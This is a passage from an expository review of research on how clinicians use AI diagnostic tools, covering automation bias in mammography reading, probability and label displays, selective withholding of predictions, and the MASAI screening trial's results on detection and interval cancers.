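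If clinicians drift this way, the threshold matters more than it would for the ideal clinician in decision theory. A hospital could make its radiologists more sensitive by lowering the tool's threshold, or cause missed cancers by setting it too high. But the experiment used only one threshold, so it cannot confirm that a lower one would have shifted the radiologists' decisions the other way. It also involved only three people, who always read without the tool first. Some of the changes must be due to ordinary variation between readings. The tool prompted at most six changes from negative to positive, so at least 10 of the 16 additional cancers detected must have another explanation, such as a different outcome in the discussion.

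### Cancers the tool did not mark

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) measured false reassurance directly in ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without a tool and, six weeks later, with software that marked any area scoring at least 10 out of 100. The researchers chose cases so that the software would often be wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and falsely marked 14 of the 20 healthy cases.

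| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Median sensitivity on the 14 cancers the tool missed | 71% | 39% |
| Median specificity on the 14 healthy cases with false marks | 21% | 39% |

The cases were the same, so their difficulty cannot explain the fall of 32 percentage points. Eye tracking gives a possible explanation. On the cancers that the tool missed, readers' eyes paused 0.44 times a second with the tool and 0.47 times without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that readers searched less hard when the tool had not marked the right area. But the change in gaze is small compared with the change in sensitivity, so readers may also have looked at the cancer and decided that an unmarked area was not worth reporting.

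In the second row of the table, readers did not simply accept the false marks, but these cases were unusual. The readers had called back 79% of these healthy women without the tool, and they still called back 61% with it. In both rows they called back fewer women with the tool, so they may have become stricter overall, as the Swedish radiologists did. The six healthy, unmarked cases are too few to show whether they did.

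This result also does not fit easily with the idea that readers drift towards the software's operating point. The software used a low cut-off for its marks, so drifting readers should have called back more of the healthy women with false marks. Perhaps readers paid attention to the scores beside the marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces an example in which a healthy woman's images carried three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area on her images without the tool, but only two did so with it. A low score may have reassured them that what they had noticed was harmless.

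The researchers advise manufacturers to choose algorithms and thresholds that miss as few cancers as possible, because readers can dismiss false marks. They add that manufacturers should do this without increasing the number of marks. AuntMinnie reports that readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none, although the heavily marked images may have been harder to read even without the marks.

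A manufacturer cannot follow both parts of this advice by changing the threshold, because only a better classifier can reduce both misses and marks. Lowering the threshold would also probably bring only a modest benefit. At the two thresholds in the same group's archive study, the tool left 12.5% and 9.1% of cancers without a correct mark. If readers' sensitivity falls by 32 points on those cancers, overall sensitivity falls by 4.0 points at the higher threshold and 2.9 at the lower one. The lower threshold would therefore prevent about one missed cancer in 100, and even that benefit disappears if the additional marks make readers dismiss slightly more of the correct ones. The experiment also did not test whether readers would keep dismissing false marks if there were more of them.

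### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Real tools make few mistakes, so some researchers add deliberate errors to the suggestions they show clinicians. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) told 27 radiologists that they were testing a new AI product, which did not exist. The radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with a suggested grade beside each one. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

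| Radiologists' experience | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Imaging Technology News (2023) described the finding as a serious impairment at every level of expertise. These are the most dramatic figures in this literature, but they do not measure missed cancers, because a radiologist can choose the wrong grade and still call the woman back. The table also compares wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice, so part of each gap could come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists.

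In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and X-rays. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Compared with this unaided baseline, predictions from a standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a systematically biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in every patient over a certain age, lowered it by 11.3 points. If these effects add up, a hospital's clinicians would be less accurate overall than without help once more than about one patient in five received biased predictions and the rest received standard ones.

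False marks on healthy patients' scans also mislead some clinicians. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated scans with a false mark "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the tool, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Taib and his co-authors are confident that readers can dismiss false marks, but this may be true only of specialists like theirs. A threshold that suits a senior radiologist could lead a trainee to order many needless tests.

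Disease was far more common in all of these sets than it is in a screening clinic. Psychologists have got closer to realistic prevalence by recruiting people without medical training, who have time for long sessions in which cancers are rare. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (2017), Kunar, Watson and colleagues trained volunteers to look for masses on mammograms. The volunteers missed fewer cancers when the tool marked them correctly, but missed a large share when it marked the wrong place or nothing. Patterson and Kunar note that people in such experiments miss more of these unmarked cancers than people working without a tool do. Kunar's volunteers lacked a radiologist's skill, but the pattern matches the one in British screening readers.

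One remedy is to have people search before they see the prompts. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people who searched first missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw the prompts immediately, and raised no more false alarms. But they missed more of the cancers that the tool had marked (11%, compared with 6%). Reviews of studies with clinicians disagree about which order is better. Vasey and colleagues found improvements more often when clinicians saw the tool's output second, while the later review of 52 clinical studies found larger gains when they saw it from the start. Both results could be right, because the better order would depend on how often the tool errs. Clinicians who see the output immediately can make full use of correct advice, but they are less protected from wrong advice.

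### What an automation bias rate measures

Researchers often summarise this kind of harm as a single rate, the share of all aided decisions in which wrong advice overturns a correct judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured this rate in 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images. Laboratories need this percentage because some genetic tests are unreliable when a sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts assessed 20 images alone and then, two weeks later, with a program's estimate. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one such test.

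In 38 of the 560 aided estimates (7%), an expert moved from the right side to the wrong side of the threshold that determines what happens to the patient after seeing a wrong prediction. In 29 estimates, a correct prediction led to the opposite change. By this measure, the program did slightly more harm than good. Yet the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had unlimited time and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds. A tool can therefore reduce the average error while moving more estimates to the wrong side of the threshold than to the right side, and researchers who report only the average error would miss this.

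A ten-second limit made these harmful changes worse but not more frequent. When wrong advice overturned a correct answer, the final estimate was off by an average of 19 points without the limit and 28 with it. Experts also gave the program's estimate more weight under time pressure. Experts with more professional experience gave it less weight.

Rosbach and her co-authors point out that their 7% is in line with the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical studies. This agreement is weak evidence about how clinicians behave, because the rate depends on how often the tool is wrong. In the eardrum study, the same rate is at most 1%, since wrong advice overturned no more than 13 of 1,300 diagnoses. That program was wrong on 5% of the photographs, whereas the pathology program made substantial errors on about half of the images, so the eardrum clinicians had fewer chances to be misled and were not necessarily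 more careful. To predict missed diagnoses, it is more useful to know how often clinicians give up a correct judgement when the tool wrongly contradicts it, together with the tool's error rate in the hospital concerned.

### What the test set does to the result

Researchers who want to study a tool's errors must include many of them in the test set, and this can reverse the overall result. Suppose that readers find 90% of the cancers marked by a tool when the readers work alone, and 95% when they use it. For the cancers it does not mark, suppose they find 71% alone and 39% with the tool, as in the eye-tracking figures.

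| Share of cancers the tool marks | Readers' sensitivity alone | Readers' sensitivity with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 65%, as in the eye-tracking set | 83.4% | 75.4% |
| 90% | 88.1% | 89.4% |
| 95% | 89.1% | 92.2% |

The readers behave identically in all three rows. With these figures, the tool helps if it marks more than about 86% of the cancers and does harm if it marks fewer. The fall from 71% to 39% is therefore compatible with the gains Gommers and her co-authors found. Neither experiment shows by itself what would happen in a screening programme, where the tool's sensitivity could be higher or lower than in the test set. Readers may also trust a tool less once they notice that it is often wrong, so with a better tool they could miss an even larger share of the cancers it leaves unmarked.

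Adding extra patients with the disease to an experiment distorts the balance between misses and false alarms. With the tool, radiologists in the Swedish experiment called back 71 fewer healthy women but missed 23 more cancers, or about 3 women spared per cancer missed. If the same percentages applied to a population in which 0.8% of women had cancer, the tool would spare about 380 women for each additional cancer missed. By net benefit, a clinician who considers a missed cancer 50 times as bad as a false alarm would reject the tool in the first case and accept it in the second. But the percentages would not stay the same, because radiologists in ordinary screening do not call back a third of healthy women, so the tool would have far fewer false alarms to prevent.

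Clinicians in an experiment can perform worse without the tool than they would in practice if they lack information they would normally have. The Swedish radiologists, for example, had no earlier images or patient histories. The original screening radiologists distinguished cancers from healthy cases better than the study's radiologists did even with the tool, partly because the original radiologists' own decisions to call patients back had led to many of the diagnoses. A tool that makes up for missing information in an experiment may help less in a clinic that has that information.

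The order and timing of the readings also matter. Most of the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed left between a week and six months between the two readings, so that clinicians would forget the cases. In four studies, clinicians saw the tool's output immediately after giving their first answer and could then change that answer. This design removes the random variation between two separate readings, but it measures a different way of working, in which clinicians commit to an answer before they see the output. Researchers can balance out the effects of learning and fatigue by having half of the clinicians start with the tool. They could separate random variation from the tool's effect by adding a group that reads the cases twice without it.

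A test also has no consequences for patients. Clinicians may report a faint shadow more readily because a false alarm won't lead to a needless biopsy. They may also be less thorough, since no patient will die of a cancer they miss. The eardrum specialists had a minute for each photograph and typically took three seconds. Evans and her co-authors avoided this problem by hiding test cases among real ones, but few others have done so.

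Most experiments also withhold the correct answers, so participants cannot learn when to trust the tool. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* found no such feedback in most of the 74 papers that Vaccaro's group analysed in 2024. People and AI together performed somewhat better in the studies that gave feedback, but this comparison between studies is tentative. Feedback might make experiments more favourable to tools without making them more realistic, since clinicians get feedback slowly in practice.

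Long-term effects are even harder to measure. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most had measured performance on short tasks rather than patient outcomes. The readers in the eye-tracking experiment had little experience with such software. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experts used to a reliable tool might not notice if a software update made it worse. Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its tool on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients.

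## Experiments on showing a probability, a label or nothing

In theory, a clinician can do more with a probability than with a flag, which doesn't show how high a patient's risk is. If the tool displays calibrated probabilities, each clinician can apply their own threshold instead of one the hospital sets for everybody, and can lower it for a patient who would be unusually harmed by a missed diagnosis.

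Using a probability also takes more skill. The clinician usually has information that the tool lacks, such as the patient's symptoms and history. To combine this information with the tool's probability, the clinician has to form an estimate, use the probability to adjust it and compare the result with the threshold, and can make a mistake at each step.

### Clinicians' own estimates

In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues surveyed 553 primary care practitioners in the United States, just over half of them still in training. Each practitioner read four short cases and estimated the chance of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The researchers compared these estimates with ranges from the medical literature. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in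 Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023), Rodman, Buckley and colleagues gave each of the same cases 100 times to GPT-4, a language model since surpassed by newer ones. The table gives the median estimates after a positive result.

| | Evidence | Practitioners | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 3–9% | 50% | 8% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise test | 2–11% | 70% | 69% |
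| Urinary infection, urine culture | 0–8% | 80% | 90% |
| Hypothetical disease and test | 2% | 95% | 2% |

The hypothetical disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%, so nearly all positive results are false.

In the realistic cases, most of the error was in practitioners' estimates before the test. They put the chance of breast cancer in a 45-year-old woman with no special risk factors at 5%, when the evidence supports 0.2% to 0.3%. Some also misjudged how much a result should change their estimates. They treated a positive exercise test as multiplying the odds of disease by 21, when it should multiply them by 2.0 to 2.7. Their median estimate stayed at 5% after a normal mammogram, which should have divided the odds by at least four. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a later study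 of 414 doctors in Istanbul, found overestimates in all six of its scenarios.

These errors mostly lead to unnecessary treatment. After a negative chest X-ray, 73% of the practitioners in the American survey would still have prescribed antibiotics. Accurate probabilities could therefore reduce overtreatment but also increase missed diagnoses. For example, a physician who intends to act at a risk of 5% but overestimates every risk fivefold is already acting at a true risk of 1%. If a tool displays the true risks and the physician keeps to 5%, patients with risks between 1% and 5% no longer get follow-up, and some of them have the disease. In the clot study, the gap between the threshold physicians stated and the one their prescribing implied was about this size.

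The survey may make clinicians look worse than they are. Morgan and colleagues suggest that many practitioners are not used to thinking in probabilities, so their questionnaire answers may be a poor guide to how they make decisions. GPT-4 did the arithmetic correctly and came close on breast cancer, but its estimates were as far off as the practitioners' for the exercise test and further off for the urine culture. A program's probabilities may therefore look precise but be badly calibrated.

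### A tool more accurate than most of its users

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of showing probabilities to 227 radiologists, who read chest X-rays from 324 patients at Stanford's hospitals. The radiologists saw an X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI tool's probabilities, or with both. For each possible abnormality, they used a slider to estimate its probability and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

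The tool, CheXpert, estimates the probability of each abnormality from the image alone. The main analysis covers airspace opacity (a white area in the lung that can be fluid, pus or blood) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. Most chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers counted one as present if five chest specialists gave it an average probability above 50%.

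Measured against the specialists, the tool had an area under the ROC curve of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The best statistical combination of a radiologist's probability and the tool's had an area of 0.88. Before starting, the radiologists saw figures on the tool's accuracy and 50 example X-rays with its output, and they had to answer questions about it correctly.

On average, seeing the tool's probabilities did not bring the radiologists' estimates any closer to the specialists'. Seeing the clinical history did, reducing their average error by 4%. The tool still influenced the radiologists, as the average gap between their probabilities and the tool's shrank by 18% when they could see its output.

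The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled each other out. Radiologists became more accurate with the tool when it gave a probability below 20%, but became less accurate and made more wrong decisions when the probability was in the middle of the range. Seeing the output helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but worsened the performance of those who would have been confident that the abnormality was absent.

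### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with a model of how the radiologists changed their minds. It uses the likelihood ratio, the number by which a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of disease:

log(final odds) = d × log(radiologist's own odds) + b × log(likelihood ratio of the tool's output).

A radiologist who combines the evidence correctly has b and d both equal to 1, and uses a likelihood ratio that includes only the information the output adds to what the radiologist already knows. The radiologists in the experiment instead gave the tool's evidence a weight of only 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, which is automation neglect. They also treated the output as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

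Suppose a radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. For someone who knew nothing else, the tool's output would multiply the odds by 4. But the tool has partly picked up the same shadow the radiologist has already taken into account, so its output should multiply this radiologist's odds by only 1.5.

| How the radiologist treats the output | Effect on the odds | Final probability |
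|---|---|---|
| As overlapping evidence, correctly | × 1.5 | 27% |
| As independent evidence, at full weight | × 4 | 50% |
| As independent evidence, at half weight | × 2 | 33% |

A weight of one half turns 4 into 2 because the weights apply to logarithms. With the weights estimated in the experiment, the answer would be about 30%, so in this case the two errors largely offset each other.

They do not always do so, because overlap can mean that an output that would otherwise raise the probability of disease should lower it. Suppose another radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%, and the tool then gives 30%. That is high compared with the average patient, so it might double the odds for someone who had not seen the X-ray. But if the tool usually gives 60% or more for a shadow like this one, 30% is a reason to worry less. If it should multiply the odds by 0.6, the correct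 probability is 38%. A radiologist who treats the output as independent evidence would instead raise the estimate, to 54% with the estimated weights.

Automation neglect alone could not cause this kind of harm. A radiologist who understands the tool's evidence correctly but gives it too little weight still moves in the right direction, though not far enough, so any resulting change in the decision is an improvement. To see how often overlap between the tool's information and the radiologist's own caused problems, the researchers estimated what each output indicated, both on its own and given the radiologist's unaided judgement.

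| The tool's output, taken on its own | Share of readings | Change in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Points the right way and does not overstate the new evidence | 25% | −9.5 points |
| Points the right way but overstates the new evidence | 52% | +3.2 points |
| Points the wrong way | 23% | +4.2 points |

The three changes, weighted by their shares, sum to almost zero, which is consistent with the flat average. A model in which radiologists allowed for the overlap fitted the data much worse. The researchers also considered whether fear of liability made radiologists adopt the higher of the two probabilities, but that rule cannot explain why radiologists lowered their estimates when the tool was confident of no disease. The researchers had not registered this modelling in advance, and it depends on their own estimates of the value of each output.

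### Fewer misses without better accuracy

Average error combines misses and false alarms, so the number of misses could have changed even if the average did not. When the tool gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although they should have lowered them. Wrongly raising an estimate is more likely to cause a false alarm than a miss.

A later analysis of 140 of these radiologists, covering 15 findings, supports this reading. Averaged across the findings, each radiologist's sensitivity rose by between 1.9 and 11.8 percentage points, while the change in specificity ranged from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 3.1. A hospital that cares much more about misses than about false alarms might therefore want to display these probabilities even though they did not improve accuracy on average.

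It would be hard to choose which radiologists should see the tool's output. In the main experiment, 48% of radiologists became more accurate with the tool. In the later analysis, none of years of experience, a speciality in chest imaging or previous use of such tools predicted who would benefit. Nor did unaided skill, when the researchers measured skill and benefit on different patients. When they used the same patients for both, weaker radiologists appeared to gain more, but only because someone who does badly on a set of cases partly through bad luck will tend to do better on the next attempt, with or without a tool.

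Clinicians' knowledge of their own accuracy may matter more. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Daniel Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) found larger gains among radiologists whose beliefs about their own accuracy were better calibrated.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case of possible airspace opacity, given the tool's probability. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and varied the cost of a miss. If a miss costs less than $100, the tool should decide almost every case alone. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of these they should not see the tool's output. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist who could see the tool's output. Like other replays, the calculation assumes that radiologists would not change how they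 read.

### Withholding the output

If uncertain or wrong predictions do harm, a developer could make the tool withhold them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), who had earlier tested biased predictions on hospital clinicians, tested this approach in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They gave 259 American clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortage of breath. The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive lung disease, any combination of these, or none, and the clinicians decided which conditions to treat. For each condition, the tool showed a score from 0 to 100 on a coloured bar running from "unlikely" to "likely", with 50 as the threshold for a positive diagnosis.

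Each clinician assessed three cases without the tool and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. For the other 134, the tool withheld predictions likely to do harm and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. These clinicians had to confirm beforehand that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether a medical condition was present or absent. The results below cover only the conditions whose predictions the researchers had selected for withholding. Nearly all of those predictions were wrong.

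| | No tool | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Conditions present but left untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Conditions absent but treated | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians left as many conditions untreated after an abstention as after a wrong prediction. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may take an abstention to mean that the tool found nothing, even though the clinicians had confirmed that it does not mean this. The scores still on the screen may also have drawn attention to the other conditions. The researchers add that in respiratory failure, leaving a patient untreated may be worse than giving an unnecessary drug.

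The unaided cases always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the rise in missed treatment from 31%. Neither can explain why the two randomised groups missed treatment equally often, because both went through the conditions in the same order.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. They withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, so that about 11% of the withheld predictions were right. A real tool would have to select predictions by their estimated uncertainty, without the correct diagnoses, so it would show some wrong predictions and withhold more of the correct ones. On the other hand, the table leaves out the predictions that everyone saw, most of which should have helped.

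The result weakens the case for deferral systems such as CoDoC, whose developers assumed that clinicians would judge a deferred case as they would without the tool. But the result may not fully apply to such systems, because CoDoC withholds its whole output, while the tool in this experiment withheld one score and showed others. In an earlier wildlife-conservation experiment that Jabbour and colleagues cite, participants saw either all of the output or none of it, and withholding it reduced the harm from wrong predictions.

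Training might also help. Among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points after an abstention, compared with 2 points among those who had. The experienced group was older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference, so the result is only a reason to study training further.

### Numbers, words and marks

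Both of these experiments compared showing numbers with showing no output, so they cannot show whether a flag would have worked better or worse than a number. Probabilities can also be displayed in different ways. According to the review *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, Tschandl and colleagues tried three displays for skin lesions: a probability for each possible diagnosis, a single probability of cancer, and pictures of similar lesions. A single probability suits the decision whether to do a biopsy, while a full list could also help with choosing the treatment.

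Psychologists have compared formats more directly in people without medical training. *Suspicious minds* (Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman, 2020) describes an experiment by Cunningham and co-workers in which people searched for clusters of dots of a particular colour. Participants found more clusters when each prompt's colour indicated the probability of a target than when all the prompts looked the same.

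Du-Crow and his co-authors had less success when they showed people numbers. About 40 people in each of two experiments searched artificial images for clusters of tiny specks, like the calcium deposits that can signal breast cancer. When they clicked on a suspicious area, a prompt might appear with a confidence value from 1 to 100. In the first experiment, participants found 66% of the clusters with these prompts and 67% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

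Participants accepted prompts more often when the confidence value was higher, whether the prompt was correct or false. The values could not help them tell correct prompts from false ones, because the researchers had based the values for correct prompts on how easy each cluster was to see and had drawn the values for false prompts at random from the same distribution.

In the second experiment, some images also carried an overall score from 1 to 10. Of the images with a score of 10, 82% contained a cluster. At every score from 1 to 7, the share was 14%. Participants nevertheless made more false alarms on images scored 5, 6 or 7 than on the same images without a score, and fewer on images scored 1, 2 or 4. They apparently assumed that each higher score meant a higher chance of a cluster. Clinicians could easily make the same mistake with an uncalibrated score such as Transpara's.

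Some tools could express uncertainty in words instead. In the experiment in which 152 untrained people searched mammograms, some groups saw the message "Cancer Present" and others saw "Cancer Likely". Both messages overstated the risk, since only 20 of the 110 images that carried them contained a cancer. "Cancer Likely" narrowed the gap between misses on flagged and unflagged images but did not reduce misses overall. One group that saw it missed a larger share of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, which the researchers could not explain. Misses were fewest when the message was "Cancer Present" and appeared only on suspicious images.

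A display can also stay hidden until the clinician asks for it. In another mammogram experiment, untrained readers who could choose whether to see the prompts looked at them for 34% of the images. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the prompts appeared automatically, but their false alarm rate was 17% instead of 30%. Making the prompts optional therefore had much the same effect as raising the tool's threshold, with more missed cancers and fewer false alarms.

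All of these participants were amateurs looking for a simple target. The experiments show that wording, scale and timing can change how many targets people miss. But they are weak evidence about which format to show radiologists, who have far more knowledge of their own to combine with the output.

### Keeping the two judgements separate

Having clinicians commit to a judgement before they see the output is one way to protect that judgement, but it does not solve double counting. In one part of the Agarwal experiment, 35 radiologists read 50 cases without the tool and then with it, and the overall pattern of results was similar. Committing first may also make people harder to persuade.

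*Beyond AI advice* analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten existing datasets, including two on skin cancer and two on finding growths during colonoscopy. People who disagreed with a tool switched to its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong.

The researchers propose a "hybrid confirmation tree" instead. If the first person and the tool disagree, a second person who has not seen the tool's output decides. The researchers simulated this by combining answers that people in the datasets had given without advice.

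| | Person advised by the tool | Hybrid confirmation tree |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, tool right: final answer follows the tool | 34% | 71% |
| Disagreement, tool wrong: final answer goes against the tool | 80% | 47% |

The tree was more accurate than people with advice in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.5 percentage points. It also found a larger share of the true positives in all ten, but did better on true negatives in only five. The tie-breaker often repeats the tool's mistake, so the tree was 12 points less accurate when the tool was wrong, but it was 10 points more accurate when the tool was right. The tools were right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses, but they would not with a tool that was wrong about half the time.

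Even when the advice came with an explanation, the tree was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. For dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer, explanations did not improve on plain advice, while the tree was 3 points more accurate.

The tree requires a second person to break the tie in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. For a first reader of average skill, the tree did 9.7 points better than advice when the tie-breaker was among the most accurate people, but 3.3 points worse when the tie-breaker was among the least accurate. A hospital that used the tree would do best to have juniors read first and seniors settle the disagreements.

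In the live arbitration study by Warren's group, arbitrators dismissed most of the additional cancers, which is a reason for caution about the simulated gains. But they knew which opinion was the tool's, so the study did not test arbitrators who judge independently. The same comparison could easily be run with the tool's opinion hidden.

A computer could combine the radiologist's probability with the tool's. The 0.88 in the Agarwal experiment came from a formula that weighted the two probabilities to match the specialists' verdicts. Such a formula allows for the overlap because the developers fit it to cases where both had given a probability. But radiologists would have to enter a probability for every finding, and might exaggerate it to get the result they wanted. Agarwal and colleagues leave that problem to later research.

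### Learning how far to trust a number

Clinicians might also learn from experience how far to trust a tool's numbers. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this in 200 people recruited online. Participants watched moving dots for one second, then saw which colour a program said had more dots and how confident it was. They judged whether the program was right and learned the result after every trial. There were equal numbers of each colour, so participants could succeed only by learning how the program's confidence related to its accuracy.

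| The program's stated confidence | Correct in trials 1–10 | Correct in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (more confident when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

After 50 trials, people could correct for a consistently overconfident or underconfident program about as well as they could read the standard one. Reversed confidence was much harder to use. Even towards the end, 44% of that group had not learned to use it, compared with fewer than 15% of each of the other groups.

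The task was much easier than a clinician's. The program was right exactly half the time, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have scored 97%. Participants also had no evidence of their own to combine with the program's, so the experiment does not show whether people can learn to stop counting shared evidence twice.

Feedback in medicine is slower, and disease is rarer. Suppose a tool predicts a 10% chance of disease for a group of patients whose true chance is 5%. By the standard calculation, a clinician would need to learn the outcomes of about 240 such patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the error. One clinician might need years to see that many. A hospital that pools its records could find the error much sooner and correct the probabilities before anyone sees them.

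## Randomised trials in clinical care

In most of the experiments described so far, no patient's care depended on the answers. In a randomised trial in clinical care, researchers randomly assign the tool to some patients or clinicians, clinicians make real decisions with it, and researchers track what happens to the patients. The groups differ only by chance at the start, so a clear difference at the end is probably due to the tool. But a trial that measures missed diagnoses needs so many patients that researchers can usually test only one way of using a tool.

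### How MASAI used its scores

The largest such trial with published results on missed cancers is MASAI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites to either reading supported by Transpara or standard double reading. Only 172 women declined to take part. Sixteen radiologists read the mammograms, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's to read.

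Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10, and the trial used three cut-offs on that scale. At scores of 8 or higher, the software also marked suspicious areas on the image. At a score of 10, a second radiologist read the examination. Examinations at 9.8 or higher on the underlying continuous scale, about the top 1%, carried an "extra high risk" label, and radiologists were told to call the woman back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported results by score for the first 39,996 women in the software group.

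| Score | Radiologists | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10, without the extra label | 2 | 2,385 | 72 | 30 |
| 10, extra high risk | 2 | 490 | 136 | 278 |

The software failed to score the other 306 examinations, which went to standard reading.

Radiologists saw the examination's score from the start, in the worklist and on the monitor, but had to read the images before turning on the marks. They therefore did their own search first, already knowing roughly how likely a cancer was. Lång and colleagues chose this order because they hoped to exploit the low-prevalence effect by making radiologists more willing to report a finding in the high-risk queue and less willing in the low-risk one.

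The radiologists called back only 189 of the 490 women with an extra-high score, and 136 of those 189 had cancer. Calling back the other 301 as well would have increased false alarms in the software group by up to half. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, found nearly the same callback rate for women with this score in the whole trial, 38.9%, and argue that it shows why radiologists should have the final say. That argument is incomplete without the number of women who were not called back and later turned out to have cancer.

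### What the trial found

The results below cover all the women in the analysis. The detection and workload results come from Hernström and her co-authors. The results on interval cancers, sensitivity and specificity come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | With the software | Standard double reading |
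|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. Chance would not readily explain the increases in detection and sensitivity, but it could readily explain the difference in interval cancers.

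The trial mainly tested whether the new procedure would result in more interval cancers than double reading. The researchers decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, given the saving in radiologists' time. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end was just within the 20% margin, so the procedure met their criterion.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that the software reduces later diagnoses by 12%, which is a stronger claim than the trial supports. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The trial is good evidence that AI-supported screening does not miss many more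 cancers than double reading, but only weak evidence that it misses fewer.

### Why interval cancers matter more than detection

A screening programme can find more cancers without reducing missed diagnoses in the usual sense, because some of the additional cancers would have been found at the next round anyway and others might never have caused symptoms. Interval cancers, by contrast, always follow a negative screening result, and Lång and colleagues note that they generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening.

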